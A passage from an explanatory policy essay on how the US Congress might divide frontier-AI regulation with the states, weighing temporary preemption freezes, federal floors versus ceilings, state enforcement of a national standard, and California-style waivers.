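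The analogy is limited because officials could learn from an electrical fire that destroyed a building before they wrote the next rule, but if a frontier model helped cause a pandemic, they would learn too late. Gradual learning therefore works better for deciding who should inspect audits than for deciding who can stop an imminent catastrophe.

### Middle positions

Some supporters of federal control want a temporary freeze on state laws. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its allies, asked Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a durable national framework. This would stop states from adding more rules that Congress might soon have to undo.

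A freeze removes much of the pressure on Congress to finish the framework, and companies that prefer no rules could delay the negotiations. Bullock also warns that if states can't regulate, Congress can't learn from their successes and mistakes. He thinks even a three-year freeze may be too long, since ChatGPT hadn't been released three years before he wrote. But he thinks a two-year freeze might work for a narrow set of laws.

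A freeze is easier to defend if federal duties start at the same time, as the June draft proposed. But states could then impose no stricter duties on frontier developers than the federal ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A federal floor avoids that problem but gives companies less uniformity than they want. How much less depends on where Congress sets the minimum. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. If Congress did this well, most states would have little reason to add more, but a low minimum would barely affect California's developers.

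Congress could also set one national standard and let the states enforce it. It did this with nutrition labels after food companies complained about conflicting state proposals, writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. For frontier AI, this would give developers a single set of duties and let federal experts write the technical standards. Attorneys general in all 50 states could bring cases, whereas only California's could in 2026. A president who disliked the law could tell federal officials to ignore it, but couldn't give state attorneys general the same order.

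State enforcement wouldn't help if the national standard was weak or out of date, since the states would have no power to improve it. A waiver like California's for car emissions would partly solve this by letting one state try stricter rules. Hung also lists waivers and joint rulemaking as ways to balance federal and state authority. But a waiver needs federal approval, which can change with the president. The first Trump administration withdrew part of California's emissions waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. If Congress wanted a state to be able to act when Washington wouldn't, it would have to write the conditions for a waiver into the statute and require officials to grant one to any state that met them.
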